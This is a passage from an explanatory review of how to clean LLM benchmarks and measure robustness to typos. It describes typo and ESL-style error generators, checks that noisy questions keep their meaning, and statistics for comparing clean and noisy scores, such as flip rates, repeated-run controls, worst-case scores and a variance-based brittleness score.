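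The greatest danger is that a correction changes an item's answer, and none of the percentages in the table measures this directly. BenchMarker checks that an item has exactly one best answer, but an item could pass even if that answer differs from the one in the key. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra distractors written by models, shows how model-written text can make an answer key unreliable. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the key is "zero". A model added the distractor "does not change", which is also right, but models that pick it lose the point. Average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that fall must come from faults like this rather than from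 harder questions.

### Correcting keys and grading

Much of the work described as cleaning a benchmark hardly changes its language. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised parts of fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, and called the results platinum benchmarks. They ran several strong models on each item and reviewed by hand only the items that at least one model got wrong. Every model correctly answered 227 of 300 items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reviewers left 43 of the other 73 unchanged, corrected the answer key for one, and rejected 29. A typo that misled none of the models would have remained, because nobody reviewed the question.

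The most striking result about a revised benchmark also concerns GSM8K. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. They worked at Stanford with 997 GSM8K items, 88 of which, or about 9%, the earlier revision had marked as invalid. (Their introduction puts the share at about 5%. A university news article, Stanford Report's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks*, turned this into 5% of benchmarks, but the figure refers to questions.)

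Their method for finding invalid items shows why typos play so small a part in this. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that average really contains everything a benchmark reveals about a model's ability, and the model's answers are otherwise independent of each other, then the chance that model $i$ gets item $j$ right must have the form

$$P(X_{ij} = 1 \mid \theta_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

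where $\theta_i$ is the ability of the model and $z_j$ the difficulty of the item. This is the Rasch model, long familiar in educational testing. Under it, a more able model has a better chance on every item. Models that get one item right should therefore tend to get others right too, and success on any item should go with a higher total score. If the data show the opposite for some item, with the weaker models doing better on it, something is probably wrong with the item, and an expert takes a look. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed up to 84% of the items flagged in this way.

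A typo that makes an item somewhat harder for every model raises the item's difficulty $z_j$, but better models still do better on it, so the method would not flag it. The method would catch a typo only if the typo hurt strong models more than weak ones, or reversed the right answer as the Thai numeral did.

The flaws the researchers did find were ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading, where a program rejects a right answer because of its form. For example, if the key is "4", the program may reject "$4.00". In a closer look at GSM8K, people judged about 30 of the first 100 items invalid, and faulty grading was the cause in 93% of those cases, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

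This makes grading the most likely reason for DeepSeek-R1's low position. A model that regularly writes its answers in a form the grading program rejects can lose many points on questions it solved. On an easy benchmark, where most models have similar scores, that is enough to put it at the bottom of the ranking. A model that solved all 909 valid items but got no credit for the 88 invalid ones would score 91.2% before the revision and 100% after.

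Whatever its exact cause, the change in rank is not evidence of how typos affect models, because misspelling was not among the flaws and nobody compared misspelled questions with corrected ones. A jump of many places can also come from a small change in score when the models' scores are close together. The same caution applies to the smaller changes in ranking that Balepur and colleagues found when they dropped badly written items, because most of their rules don't concern spelling either.

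### What to record

To measure how correcting the language changes a score, a researcher needs each item before and after correction. A carefully cleaned benchmark therefore includes the original text of every item, even dropped ones, alongside any corrected text. The platinum benchmarks do this in part. Each item has its original fields, its old and new answer keys, and a label showing whether a person verified, revised or rejected it. Rejected items remain in the files, so anyone can restore them and measure how much rejecting them changed the scores.

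Editors should record each edit separately, noting where in the item it occurs and what kind it is, such as a typo correction or a rewording. The location matters because corrections to distractors and to the correct option tend to move scores in opposite directions. Rewording also changes scores, so an editor who corrects a typo and also smooths the sentence should record two edits.

The last thing to record is a check that the edits have not changed the correct answer. A program can help by listing every edit to a number, a name or a word such as "not". Someone who knows the subject and has not seen the answer key should also answer the edited item and look for a second option that could be right. If their answer differs from the key, the editor can check the original text to see whether the edit caused the problem or the key was already wrong.

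## Making a noisy version of a benchmark

A researcher can inject errors into a copy of the clean version of a benchmark and score the same model on both. Two researchers who both add "typos to 10% of words" can produce texts of very different difficulty, depending on how they make the errors.

### Earlier paired tests

This design is older than chatbots. GeCo, a program that Tran and two co-authors published in 2013, corrupts personal records in controlled ways to test software that matches records of the same person. In 2018 Belinkov and Bisk ran translation systems on misspelled text and found them sensitive to both artificial and natural errors, according to *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025). ImageNet-C, released in 2019 to test image recognition, contains copies of a standard set of photographs with fifteen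 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths.

CheckList, from 2020, turned such experiments into a general method for testing language software. Developers write many small tests, some of which make a harmless change to a sentence, such as a typo, and require the prediction to stay the same. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) object that developers have to design these tests themselves and that sentences from templates vary little. They instead use GPT-4o to alter existing test items, one defined change at a time, such as a dropped letter, a passive verb or a negation.

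Meanwhile, most studies wrote their own code for adding typos, so a result for "typos" in one paper and a result for "typos" in another need not refer to the same edit. Tran built perturber to fix this. It offers 68 named perturbations in 11 families, from typos and merged words to look-alike letters and extra blank lines, and each call applies exactly one. The caller also passes a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, so anyone with the same text, settings and seed gets the same typos. (That guarantee excludes perturbations that need a language model, such as paraphrases.)

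### MulTypo step by step

MulTypo is a typo generator for twelve languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, designed it to imitate the errors people make on physical keyboards. The user sets an error rate $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The target number of errors for a text of $n$ words is $\tau n$, rounded to a whole number, and the program adds errors one at a time.

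At a rate of 0.2, MulTypo adds two errors to a ten-word sentence, such as the invented example "The old train leaves the station at seven every morning."

It first draws a word. Longer words attract more typos, so the chance of drawing a word $w$ grows with the square root of its length:

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v} \sqrt{|v|}}$$

Here $|w|$ is the number of characters in the word, and the sum runs over all the words $v$ in the text. If the program draws a one-letter word or a number, it picks another word. It protects numbers, whether written in digits or as words like "seven", because changing a number can change the answer. It also skips any word that contains a protected string, so if "ten" is protected, "often" never gets a typo. Among the nine words that remain, "station" has a 14% chance of being picked and "at" has a 7.5% chance.

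Suppose it draws "station". Then it picks a position in the word. People seldom mistype the first letter, so that letter has a weight of zero. The second letter has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between. In "station", the "n" has a 22% chance of being picked and the first "t" has an 11% chance.

The program then picks one of four operations at random. It inserts an extra character with a probability of 15.25%, and it replaces a character, deletes one or swaps two neighbours with a probability of 28.25% each. Insertions are less likely because a 2012 study of keystroke logs found them to be less common in real typing. A replacement uses the key directly to the left or right, so replacing the "o" in "station" gives either "statiin" or "statipn". In this example, the program produces "statipn".

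After each error, MulTypo halves the weight of the word it has just damaged, to spread the errors out. The chance that the second error also lands in "station" is now 7.6%, and "morning" is the most likely choice, at 15%. If the program picks a swap for "morning", it can only exchange letters that a touch typist types with different hands, because such swaps happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It can produce "mornign", since the right hand types "n" and the left types "g", but not "mornnig", since the right hand types both "i" and "n". With "mornign", the noisy sentence is "The old train leaves the statipn at seven every mornign."

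A final check stops one error from undoing another. Without it, the program could turn "word" into "eord" and back, and count two errors in a word that had not changed.

Zhao and colleagues asked people whether the results looked like typing mistakes that a person might make. Each participant saw 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a naive generator, which performs the same four operations without regard to the keyboard. For English, 28 participants judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages. In Arabic, the naive generator scored slightly higher, 6.6 to 6.0, but the difference could be due to chance.

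These ratings show that MulTypo's errors look more natural than random ones. They don't show whether the errors look real, because participants saw no sentences with genuine typos and we don't know how those would have scored. Two thirds of the sentences also had error rates of 40% or 70%, and the ratings fell as the rate rose. The choice of generator does affect benchmark scores. At the 70% rate, one small model solved 39% of a set of maths problems with MulTypo's errors and only 12% with random ones.

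MulTypo models the slips of people who know how to spell. Zhao and colleagues note that it does not model phone keyboards or autocorrect. It also will not produce "definately", because "a" is not near "i" on the keyboard. Other generators cover some of these gaps. One of perturber's two built-in typo generators adds common misspellings and phonetic slips to the keyboard errors. Schmidtová and colleagues based some of their errors on documented confusions of native speakers and learners, which turn "Translate this" into "Tranzlate thees". Researchers can also take misspellings from a record of what people typed. Zhao and colleagues tried this with WikiTypos, a collection of corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, but some of its "typos" replace one word with another that has a different meaning.

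### Grammar mistakes and other writing systems

A program can add typing errors without any knowledge of grammar, but to add grammar mistakes it has to recognise plurals, articles and prepositions. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) rewrites benchmarks from standard American English into 38 varieties. Eighteen are dialects, whose features are not errors. The other twenty imitate English as a second language (ESL), with one variety for each combination of ten first languages and two proficiency levels, basic and intermediate.

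Lee and colleagues chose which mistakes to imitate by running a grammar checker over learners' essays and testing statistically which mistakes were typical of each first language at each level. They found about ten for each combination of language and level. For the levels, they used the English Grammar Profile, a catalogue of 1,222 things that learners can do at different stages, and removed anything above the chosen level.

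GPT-4 then wrote a guideline for each feature, with steps for deciding whether the feature can apply to a sentence and then for applying it. A smaller language model, Gemma 2 27B, follows the guidelines one after another in random order. After each change, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the new sentence with the original and rejects the change if the meaning differs. Trans-EnV could have used fixed rules in code instead of having a language model interpret written ones. Fixed rules would give the same output every time, but Lee and colleagues rejected them because somebody has to write each one by hand and they miss much of the variation in real language.

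One of their examples begins "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert." The first feature replaces plurals with singulars, giving "Joe has twice as many car as Robert." The second drops prepositions, giving "Joe has twice many car Robert." A reader can probably still work out who has more cars, but has to reconstruct the comparison that the maths problem depends on.

A typical question gets about two such changes. Before making them, Trans-EnV replaces difficult words until no more than 15% of the vocabulary is above the learner's level, and it drops questions that it cannot simplify enough. The ESL version therefore mixes rewording with grammar mistakes. To measure the effect of grammar mistakes alone, a researcher would have to apply only the features typical of a first language and leave the vocabulary unchanged.

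Japanese needs a different kind of generator because many people type Japanese words by sound in Latin letters, which a program called an input-method editor converts into Japanese characters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) give the example of "sanka" (participation), which the editor converts into 参加. Mistyping it as "sanak" produces 三亜k, which is meaningless. In English, the same slip would only swap two letters, but here none of the original characters remain. To imitate such errors, Mibayashi and Ohshima convert a word into Latin letters, swap or replace some of them, and convert the result back.

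A hurried user who types correctly may still accept the wrong suggestion. For example, "sanka" is also the sound of 酸化 (oxidation). The generator imitates this error with a list of words that sound alike. The last two of its five error types affect Latin text. In one, the user forgets to switch the editor off, and "minecraft" becomes a mix of Japanese and Latin characters. In the other, "AI" appears in the wide letters that Japanese fonts include.

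Mibayashi and Ohshima changed 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question, with a minimum of one. This rate alone doesn't show how badly a question is damaged, because wide letters leave a word readable, while a wrong suggestion replaces it with another correctly spelled word, so a reader may not notice the error. Chinese raises the same difficulty because people usually type it by sound too, so Zhao and colleagues left it out of MulTypo.

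### Which text, and how many copies

Most of these studies add errors to the question and leave the answer options unchanged. This is sensible for multiple choice, since typos that fall mostly on the wrong options can favour the right one. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) made nine noisy versions of each benchmark by adding wrong, doubled or missing letters to the questions at three rates. They changed the options only in separate versions without typos, where they swapped in phrases such as "None of these".

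Schmidtová and colleagues did the reverse and put errors only in the instruction. "Translate this from German to English" might become "Tranzlate dhiss from German to English", while the language names and the sentence to translate stayed intact. This tests whether a model still understands what to do, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept the instructions clean to test how well a model handles the material itself. The two sets of results therefore measure different abilities, even where both concern translation.

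Prompts often include worked examples as well. Mibayashi and Ohshima put five from the clean benchmark before each question, so every prompt showed the expected format in correct Japanese before any typos appeared. A user who types a single misspelled question doesn't provide such examples.

The effect of a random error depends partly on where it happens to fall. In "What is the boiling point of ethanol?", a typo in "the" does no harm, but one that turns "ethanol" into "methanol" changes which substance the question is about. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), which tested systems that search a collection of documents before they answer, describes five noisy copies of every query. Schmidtová and colleagues made 20 versions of each instruction for every setting of their spelling errors. An instruction applies to every item in the test,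 so one unlucky typo in it could distort the whole score. When the errors are in the questions, their effects largely even out over a thousand items, so a single noisy copy can give a fair average. A claim about which items a model gets wrong still needs several copies.

Adding random errors lets researchers estimate how a model does on typical noisy text. To find out how badly it can do, some researchers search for the errors that lower its performance most. Otmakhova and colleagues describe how these searches can use the model's own loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, to choose the changes. The results are useful for security, since an attacker can choose typos too, but they are a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary users' typos, which aren't chosen to do damage. The search also tailors the errors to one model, so two models searched separately are tested on different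 text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each random noisy copy of a question has an independent 5% chance of making a model fail when it had answered the original correctly. Over 20 copies, the average loss is 5%, but the chance that the model fails on at least one copy is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Reporting the average and reporting the worst copy would therefore give very different but correct descriptions of the same model.

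### How many errors

Error rates can be given per word or per letter. In a text of five-letter words, one wrong letter in 10% of the words is only 2% of the letters. If every letter instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, then $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of five-letter words contain an error, and so do 65% of ten-letter words. A "10% typo rate" can therefore mean errors in 10% of the words or in about half of them. Long words are much more likely than short ones to contain an error when the rate is fixed per letter, and equally likely when it is fixed per word. MulTypo's square root lies between the two.

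Specifying an error rate and its unit still doesn't determine how much of the text changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors affect language models that check texts for social bias, and compares the nominal error rate with the share of tokens that actually changed. At a nominal 30%, that share was 16% for missing punctuation and capitals, between 25% and 29% for typos and informal spellings, and 47% for a mixture. The paper's typo generator falls short of the nominal rate partly because it skips words shorter than three letters. MulTypo can also fall short, because a second error may land in a word that already has one.

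The studies use widely different settings:

| Study | Text with errors | Nominal rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* | Search query | 10% and 25% of words |
| Kodavali and Singh | Question | 10%, 30% and 50% of words |
| Zhao and colleagues | Item without the instruction | 10%, 40% and 70% of words |
| Romanou and colleagues | Question | 50% of words, with a 50% chance for each character |
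| Schmidtová and colleagues | Instruction | Up to 40%, by character |

There is little evidence about which of these rates is realistic. Ryu and colleagues treat a 30% typo rate as closest to what people write, citing a 2014 study in which about a quarter of the words in text messages departed from standard spelling. But not all nonstandard spellings are typos. People who write "u" for "you" usually do so on purpose, and a model has probably seen "u" far more often than "yoi". Ryu and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which about a quarter of the tokens on Twitter were missing from a dictionary. The figure for edited English was 17%, which suggests that dictionaries lack many legitimate words, such as names. The rate on Twitter was about 8 percentage points higher, and that difference includes slang as well as mistakes.

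Both figures are more than ten years old, and neither concerns chatbots. People may write more carefully to a chatbot than to a friend, or less carefully because it usually understands them. Until someone counts the errors in a large sample of real prompts, a rate of 10% of words is easier to defend than 40% or 70%. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* treats 70% as a stress test. High rates are useful for finding the rate at which a model fails, but a score at 70% doesn't predict how well the model will work for ordinary users.

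### Checking that the question survives

A noisy version tests tolerance of errors only if a careful reader could still answer its questions. Three attempts to check this produced very different figures.

Romanou and colleagues examined the four perturbations in Brittlebench that seemed most likely to destroy information: typos, missing function words, merged words and split words. They took 100 examples of each perturbation from each of six benchmarks and used GPT-5 to check whether the noisy version had lost any information needed to reach the same answer as the original. Five of the 2,400 examples failed, so 99.8% passed. Some failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a small change can alter the logic, or a missing "of" or "to" between two quantities.

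For perturber, Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the original and altered texts meant the same. It judged that they did for 74% of word-level changes and for 100% of layout changes, such as extra spaces. Tran also measured how many characters each change altered, because a judge would find the same meaning in two texts that hardly differ.

In the study of typos and ESL-style English, two members of the research team compared each noisy prompt with its original, and a third settled disagreements. A prompt passed only if it kept both its overall meaning and the key information for the task. With typos generated by MulTypo, 88.3% of prompts passed at a typo rate of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. With only 45 prompts at each rate, these figures are uncertain by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points either way.

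Differences in the criteria explain part of the gap. The error rate doesn't, because Brittlebench's typo setting is nominally harsher than MulTypo at 0.4, yet almost everything passed. Romanou and colleagues asked whether the correct answer stayed the same, and a question can lose much of its meaning before its answer changes, especially when the options reveal what it is about. Tran asked about the meaning instead. The human raters required both the meaning and the key information to be preserved, and half of their six benchmarks consist of open-ended tasks, where one wrong letter can spoil an instruction that asks for a particular keyword.

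Perturber's 74% figure also covers more than typos. Its word-level changes include synonyms, missing function words and confusions such as "their" for "there", and the test used only six short texts. The figure shows that some word-level changes can alter the meaning, but it is not an estimate of how often typos do.

The judges probably matter as well. In Brittlebench, three experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge, GPT-5, agreed with them in 94% of cases. If GPT-5 passed nearly everything in that sample too, most of the other 6% must be items that the experts failed and GPT-5 passed. The experts agreed with each other in only 89% of cases, so in about 11% of comparisons one expert thought that something was missing and the other did not. A human pass rate of around 94% therefore seems more likely than 99.8%, and 94% is close to the 88.3% for MulTypo at its lowest rate.

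Trans-EnV gives another reason to doubt automatic checks. It uses Llama 3.3 70B to reject every change that alters the meaning, but this check evidently let many damaged questions through. When people examined 360 of the ESL-style prompts, between 60.0% and 73.3% had kept their meaning and key information, depending on the first language. A strong language model may accept garbled sentences because it can infer what they were meant to say.

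Human ratings are also noisy. In a separate sample with both ESL-style changes and typos, 91.7% of prompts passed at the 0.1 rate, more than with typos alone. Adding changes can hardly restore lost information, so the difference must come from the choice of prompts, which were based on only 12 originals, or from inconsistent ratings.

All three checks also share a weakness: the judge saw the original next to the noisy text. Anyone who has just read "the capital of France" will have little trouble with "teh captial of Frnace". A stricter check hides the original and asks people to answer the noisy item. Otmakhova and colleagues did this for four of their six tasks. Annotators first rejected texts that lacked the intended change or had become unnatural. For most kinds of change, 70–90% of items passed. Annotators then answered each remaining item without knowing the original answer. The researchers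 dropped items when annotators said they were unsure, and replaced the answer key when the annotators' answer differed from it.

A test of typos should also drop items whose correct answer has changed, since the errors have changed their meaning. Any item dropped from the noisy version has to be dropped from the clean version too, so that both scores cover the same questions. At high error rates this shrinks the test considerably, and it probably favours wordy questions, where a reader can work out a garbled word from the rest of the text.

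## Comparing scores on clean and noisy versions

If the clean and noisy versions contain the same items, a researcher can run a model on both and subtract one score from the other. The difference doesn't show how many answers changed, and part of it can come from chance or from the program that grades the answers.

### Measuring the drop

The absolute drop is the clean score $C$ minus the noisy score $N$, in percentage points. The relative drop, $(C - N)/C$, is the same difference as a share of the clean score. Conditional accuracy is the model's accuracy on the noisy versions of the items it answered correctly when they were clean.

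Suppose two models take a 100-item test. Typos make model A lose 11 items it had right and gain 2 it had wrong. Model B loses 4 and gains 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 90% | 80% |
| Noisy score | 81% | 78% |
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 2 points |
| Relative drop | 10% | 2.5% |
| Conditional accuracy | 79 of 90, or 88% | 76 of 80, or 95% |

B is more robust by all three measures, but A scores higher on both versions. A is still the better choice for users who make this many typos. B's robustness would matter if the users' text were much noisier than the test text, because A's score might then fall below B's.

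Absolute and relative drops can rank models differently. A fall from 90% to 84% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 35%, but smaller as a share of the original score (7% against 12.5%). If each question has four options, the weaker model's loss is more serious still, because guessing alone scores about 25%. That model lost 5 of the 15 points it had above guessing, or a third, while the stronger one lost 6 of its 65, or less than a tenth.

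Conditional accuracy leaves out items that the model could not answer anyway. Tsuji and colleagues used this design, testing each model only on word definitions that it could solve without typos. The measure is biased, however, if a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 items right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. It will answer about 900 correctly on the clean version. On a second run of the clean version, it will get about 850 of those 900 right, so its conditional accuracy is about 94% even without typos. Its total score stays at about 900 because it also gets about 50 of the items it missed the first time.

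### Flips

A flip is an item whose result changes between the two versions. If $b$ of $n$ items change from right to wrong and $c$ change from wrong to right, then

$$\text{drop} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions, and adding typos changes 60 of its answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The score drops by only 1 percentage point, although the typos changed the result on 110 questions, or about one in nine. A developer who looks only at the scores would conclude that typos hardly affect this model.

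When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", each model's overall accuracy barely changed, but about fifty of its answers changed. Fifty would be about 4% of ARC-Challenge, the benchmark from which Tran took his examples.

Flips became a common measure in research on compression, which makes models smaller and cheaper to run. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that a compressed model could keep nearly the same accuracy as the original even though many of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls the difference in accuracy the net change and the flips the gross change, and recommends reporting both.

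The flip counts can also help show whether a drop is due to chance. If typos did no net harm, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference $b - c$ would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b + c}$. With 110 flips that is 10.5, so a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance. If the flips had split 90 to 20, the difference would be almost seven standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses this comparison.

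*GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of models that locate buttons and other elements on a computer screen, shows why the direction of the flips matters. A change in style altered 698 of 4,680 results, making 378 worse and 320 better, and the paper reports that the net effect was indistinguishable from zero. Another perturbation altered about as many results (726) but did significant net harm. By the coin-toss calculation, the style change's difference of 58 is 2.2 standard deviations, which would be borderline evidence of harm. But that calculation assumes the results are independent, and these came from several models and several ways of asking, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

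Some papers count every change of answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one perturbation changed about 19.5% of the answers of both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT's by 8. The paper infers that Qwen switched more often between wrong answers, but Qwen could instead have corrected more of its mistakes. Its figures fit a model that went from right to wrong on 6% of the items and switched between wrong answers on 13.5%. They fit equally well a model that went from right to wrong on 12.75% and from wrong to right on 6.75%. Separate counts of all three kinds of change are needed to tell which happened.

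A low flip rate is not always a good sign, since a model that answers "A" to every question never flips and has no drop in accuracy. Less accurate models also tend to flip more. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studied the effect of reordering answer options, found a rank correlation of −0.94 between flip rate and accuracy, even when it measured them on different items. This makes it hard to compare the flip rates of a strong and a weak model, because part of the difference reflects how much each model knows.

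### Repeating the clean version

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gets an item right with probability $p$, the results of two runs will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for an item it gets right half the time. Some of the items that a model gets right in one version and wrong in the other would therefore have changed even without typos.

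Some results change between runs even when the text is the same. To estimate how many, researchers can run the clean version several times and count the items whose results differ between runs. If 110 of 1,000 items differ between the clean and noisy versions, and 80 differ between two clean runs, the typos have added about 30 changes.

The control is useful even when the random choice of words plays little part. *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of shortcuts that make models faster to run, restarted the same system three times and sent it the same requests each time. Between any two runs, 25 to 62 items (0.74% to 1.83%) came out differently. A single repetition isn't enough, however. The paper also treated one of the three runs as if it came from a modified system and compared it with the other two. That run failed the test for excess flips, even though the system was unchanged, because the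 other two runs happened to be the most similar pair, which made the expected number of flips too low.

Such controls can remove an apparent effect altogether. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compared reordering the options with asking the same question again, and only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed clearly more of its answers when the options were reordered.

Repeated runs also make small drops easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the uncertainty of a score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set would have given a different score. Averaging over runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Comparing two results question by question reduces data noise, because a question that is hard in one is usually hard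 in the other.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them and only their total scores are compared, the difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4 points. The same method can compare one model's scores on two versions of a test. It should work at least as well there, since a model's results on a question and on its misspelled copy are usually very similar.

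Repeating the clean version shows how often answers change when the text stays the same, but not whether typos do more harm than other small edits. For that, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose a harmless rewording as a kind of placebo. In a test on 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them when the patient's gender was changed, and in 14.1% when only one sentence was paraphrased. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% alone isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

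Yang and colleagues also had a language model write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. With these paraphrases as a control, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier study of medical prompts were still significant. But a clear gender bias remained in a test where models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

Whether a study of typos needs such a placebo depends on its claim. If typos lower a model's score by 5 points, users who make typos get worse answers, even if rewording would have lowered it just as much. But to show that the model has trouble with spelling in particular, the study must show that typos lower the score more than a rewording of similar size.

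Flip rates have another weakness that Yang and colleagues point out. If typos lower the probability of the chosen answer from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the flip rate doesn't register the change. They therefore also use measures that compare the probabilities directly, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

Here $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ are the probabilities of option $k$ before and after the edit. With two options, the divergence is 0.05 if the probability of one falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and zero if the probabilities don't change. In their experiments, such measures detected effects far more reliably than flip rates. The divergence doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, but if the item has an answer key, a researcher can track the probability of the correct option. Both methods need access to the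 model's probabilities.

### Worst-case scores

Instead of averaging over several noisy versions, an evaluator can count an item as correct only if the model gets every version right. If $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when the model answers item $i$ correctly in version $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the score over $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j Y_{ij}.$$

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) was an early large evaluation of language models to score robustness by a model's worst result across the versions of each input. It made mild changes that occur in ordinary writing, such as different capitalisation and common misspellings, to inputs for question answering, text classification and information retrieval. It did not change the inputs for tasks where the model writes a long text, because it is hard to specify how a changed prompt should change the ideal answer.

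HELM also included tests where the edit changes both the meaning and the right answer. These tests catch a model that answers "A" to every question, which would otherwise look perfectly robust to typos. HELM ran them on only two benchmarks because people had to write the altered items and few sets of such items existed.

Romanou and colleagues use a different kind of worst case in Brittlebench. They group similar perturbations, calculate the model's accuracy under each one, and report the drop to the lowest accuracy in the group. Suppose a model gets 90% with typos and 90% with split words, but misses different items each time. Its lowest accuracy in the group is 90%. HELM's method would give 80%, because the model gets one of the two versions wrong for 20% of the items.

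Worst-case scores fall as the number of versions grows, so two studies can be compared only if they used the same number. Random variation in a model's answers can also lower these scores. If a model has a 90% chance of answering an item correctly each time, its chance of answering all ten identical clean copies correctly is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A fair comparison would therefore set the worst of ten noisy versions against the worst of ten clean runs.

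### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also try to measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the prompt and how much from the difficulty of the items. Like Wang, they use the law of total variance, but with different versions of the prompt in place of repeated runs.

Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of item $i$ that the model answers correctly, and $\bar{p}$ its overall accuracy. The distance of any single result from the overall accuracy then has two parts:

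$$Y_{ij} - \bar{p} = (p_i - \bar{p}) + (Y_{ij} - p_i)$$

The variance is the average of the square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2(p_i - \bar{p})(Y_{ij} - p_i)$. For each item, the differences $Y_{ij} - p_i$ add up to zero over the versions, so the cross term disappears from the average. The average square of $Y_{ij} - p_i$ within an item is $p_i(1 - p_i)$, because the results are all zeros and ones. This leaves

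$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}.$$

The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. To get one score for a model, Romanou and colleagues add up each part across all benchmarks before dividing.

Here is an invented case with four items under four conditions, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one:

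| Item | Clean | Typos | Split words | Extra spaces | $p_i$ | $(p_i - \bar{p})^2$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.25. Difficulty and prompt sensitivity each contribute 0.125, so the brittleness score is one half. Items 1 and 4 contribute only to difficulty, because the model always gets the same result on them, while items 2 and 3 contribute only to prompt sensitivity.

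The formula treats the clean version like any other condition. If the model had failed item 2 on the clean text and with typos but passed it with split words and with extra spaces, the brittleness score would be the same, even though those last two changes would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. The score measures how much results vary, so the drop is still needed to show whether they got worse.

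A more serious problem is that the score is the prompt part's share of the total variance, so it can be high even when the prompt part is tiny. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 items right and gets each of the other two right in half of the conditions. Its accuracy is 99%, and the total variance is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The prompt part is $2 \times 0.25 / 100 = 0.005$, so the brittleness score is 0.505. This is slightly higher than in the four-item example, although the prompt part is 25 times smaller. If the model were inconsistent in this way on only one item in a million and always got the rest right, the score would still be about one half.

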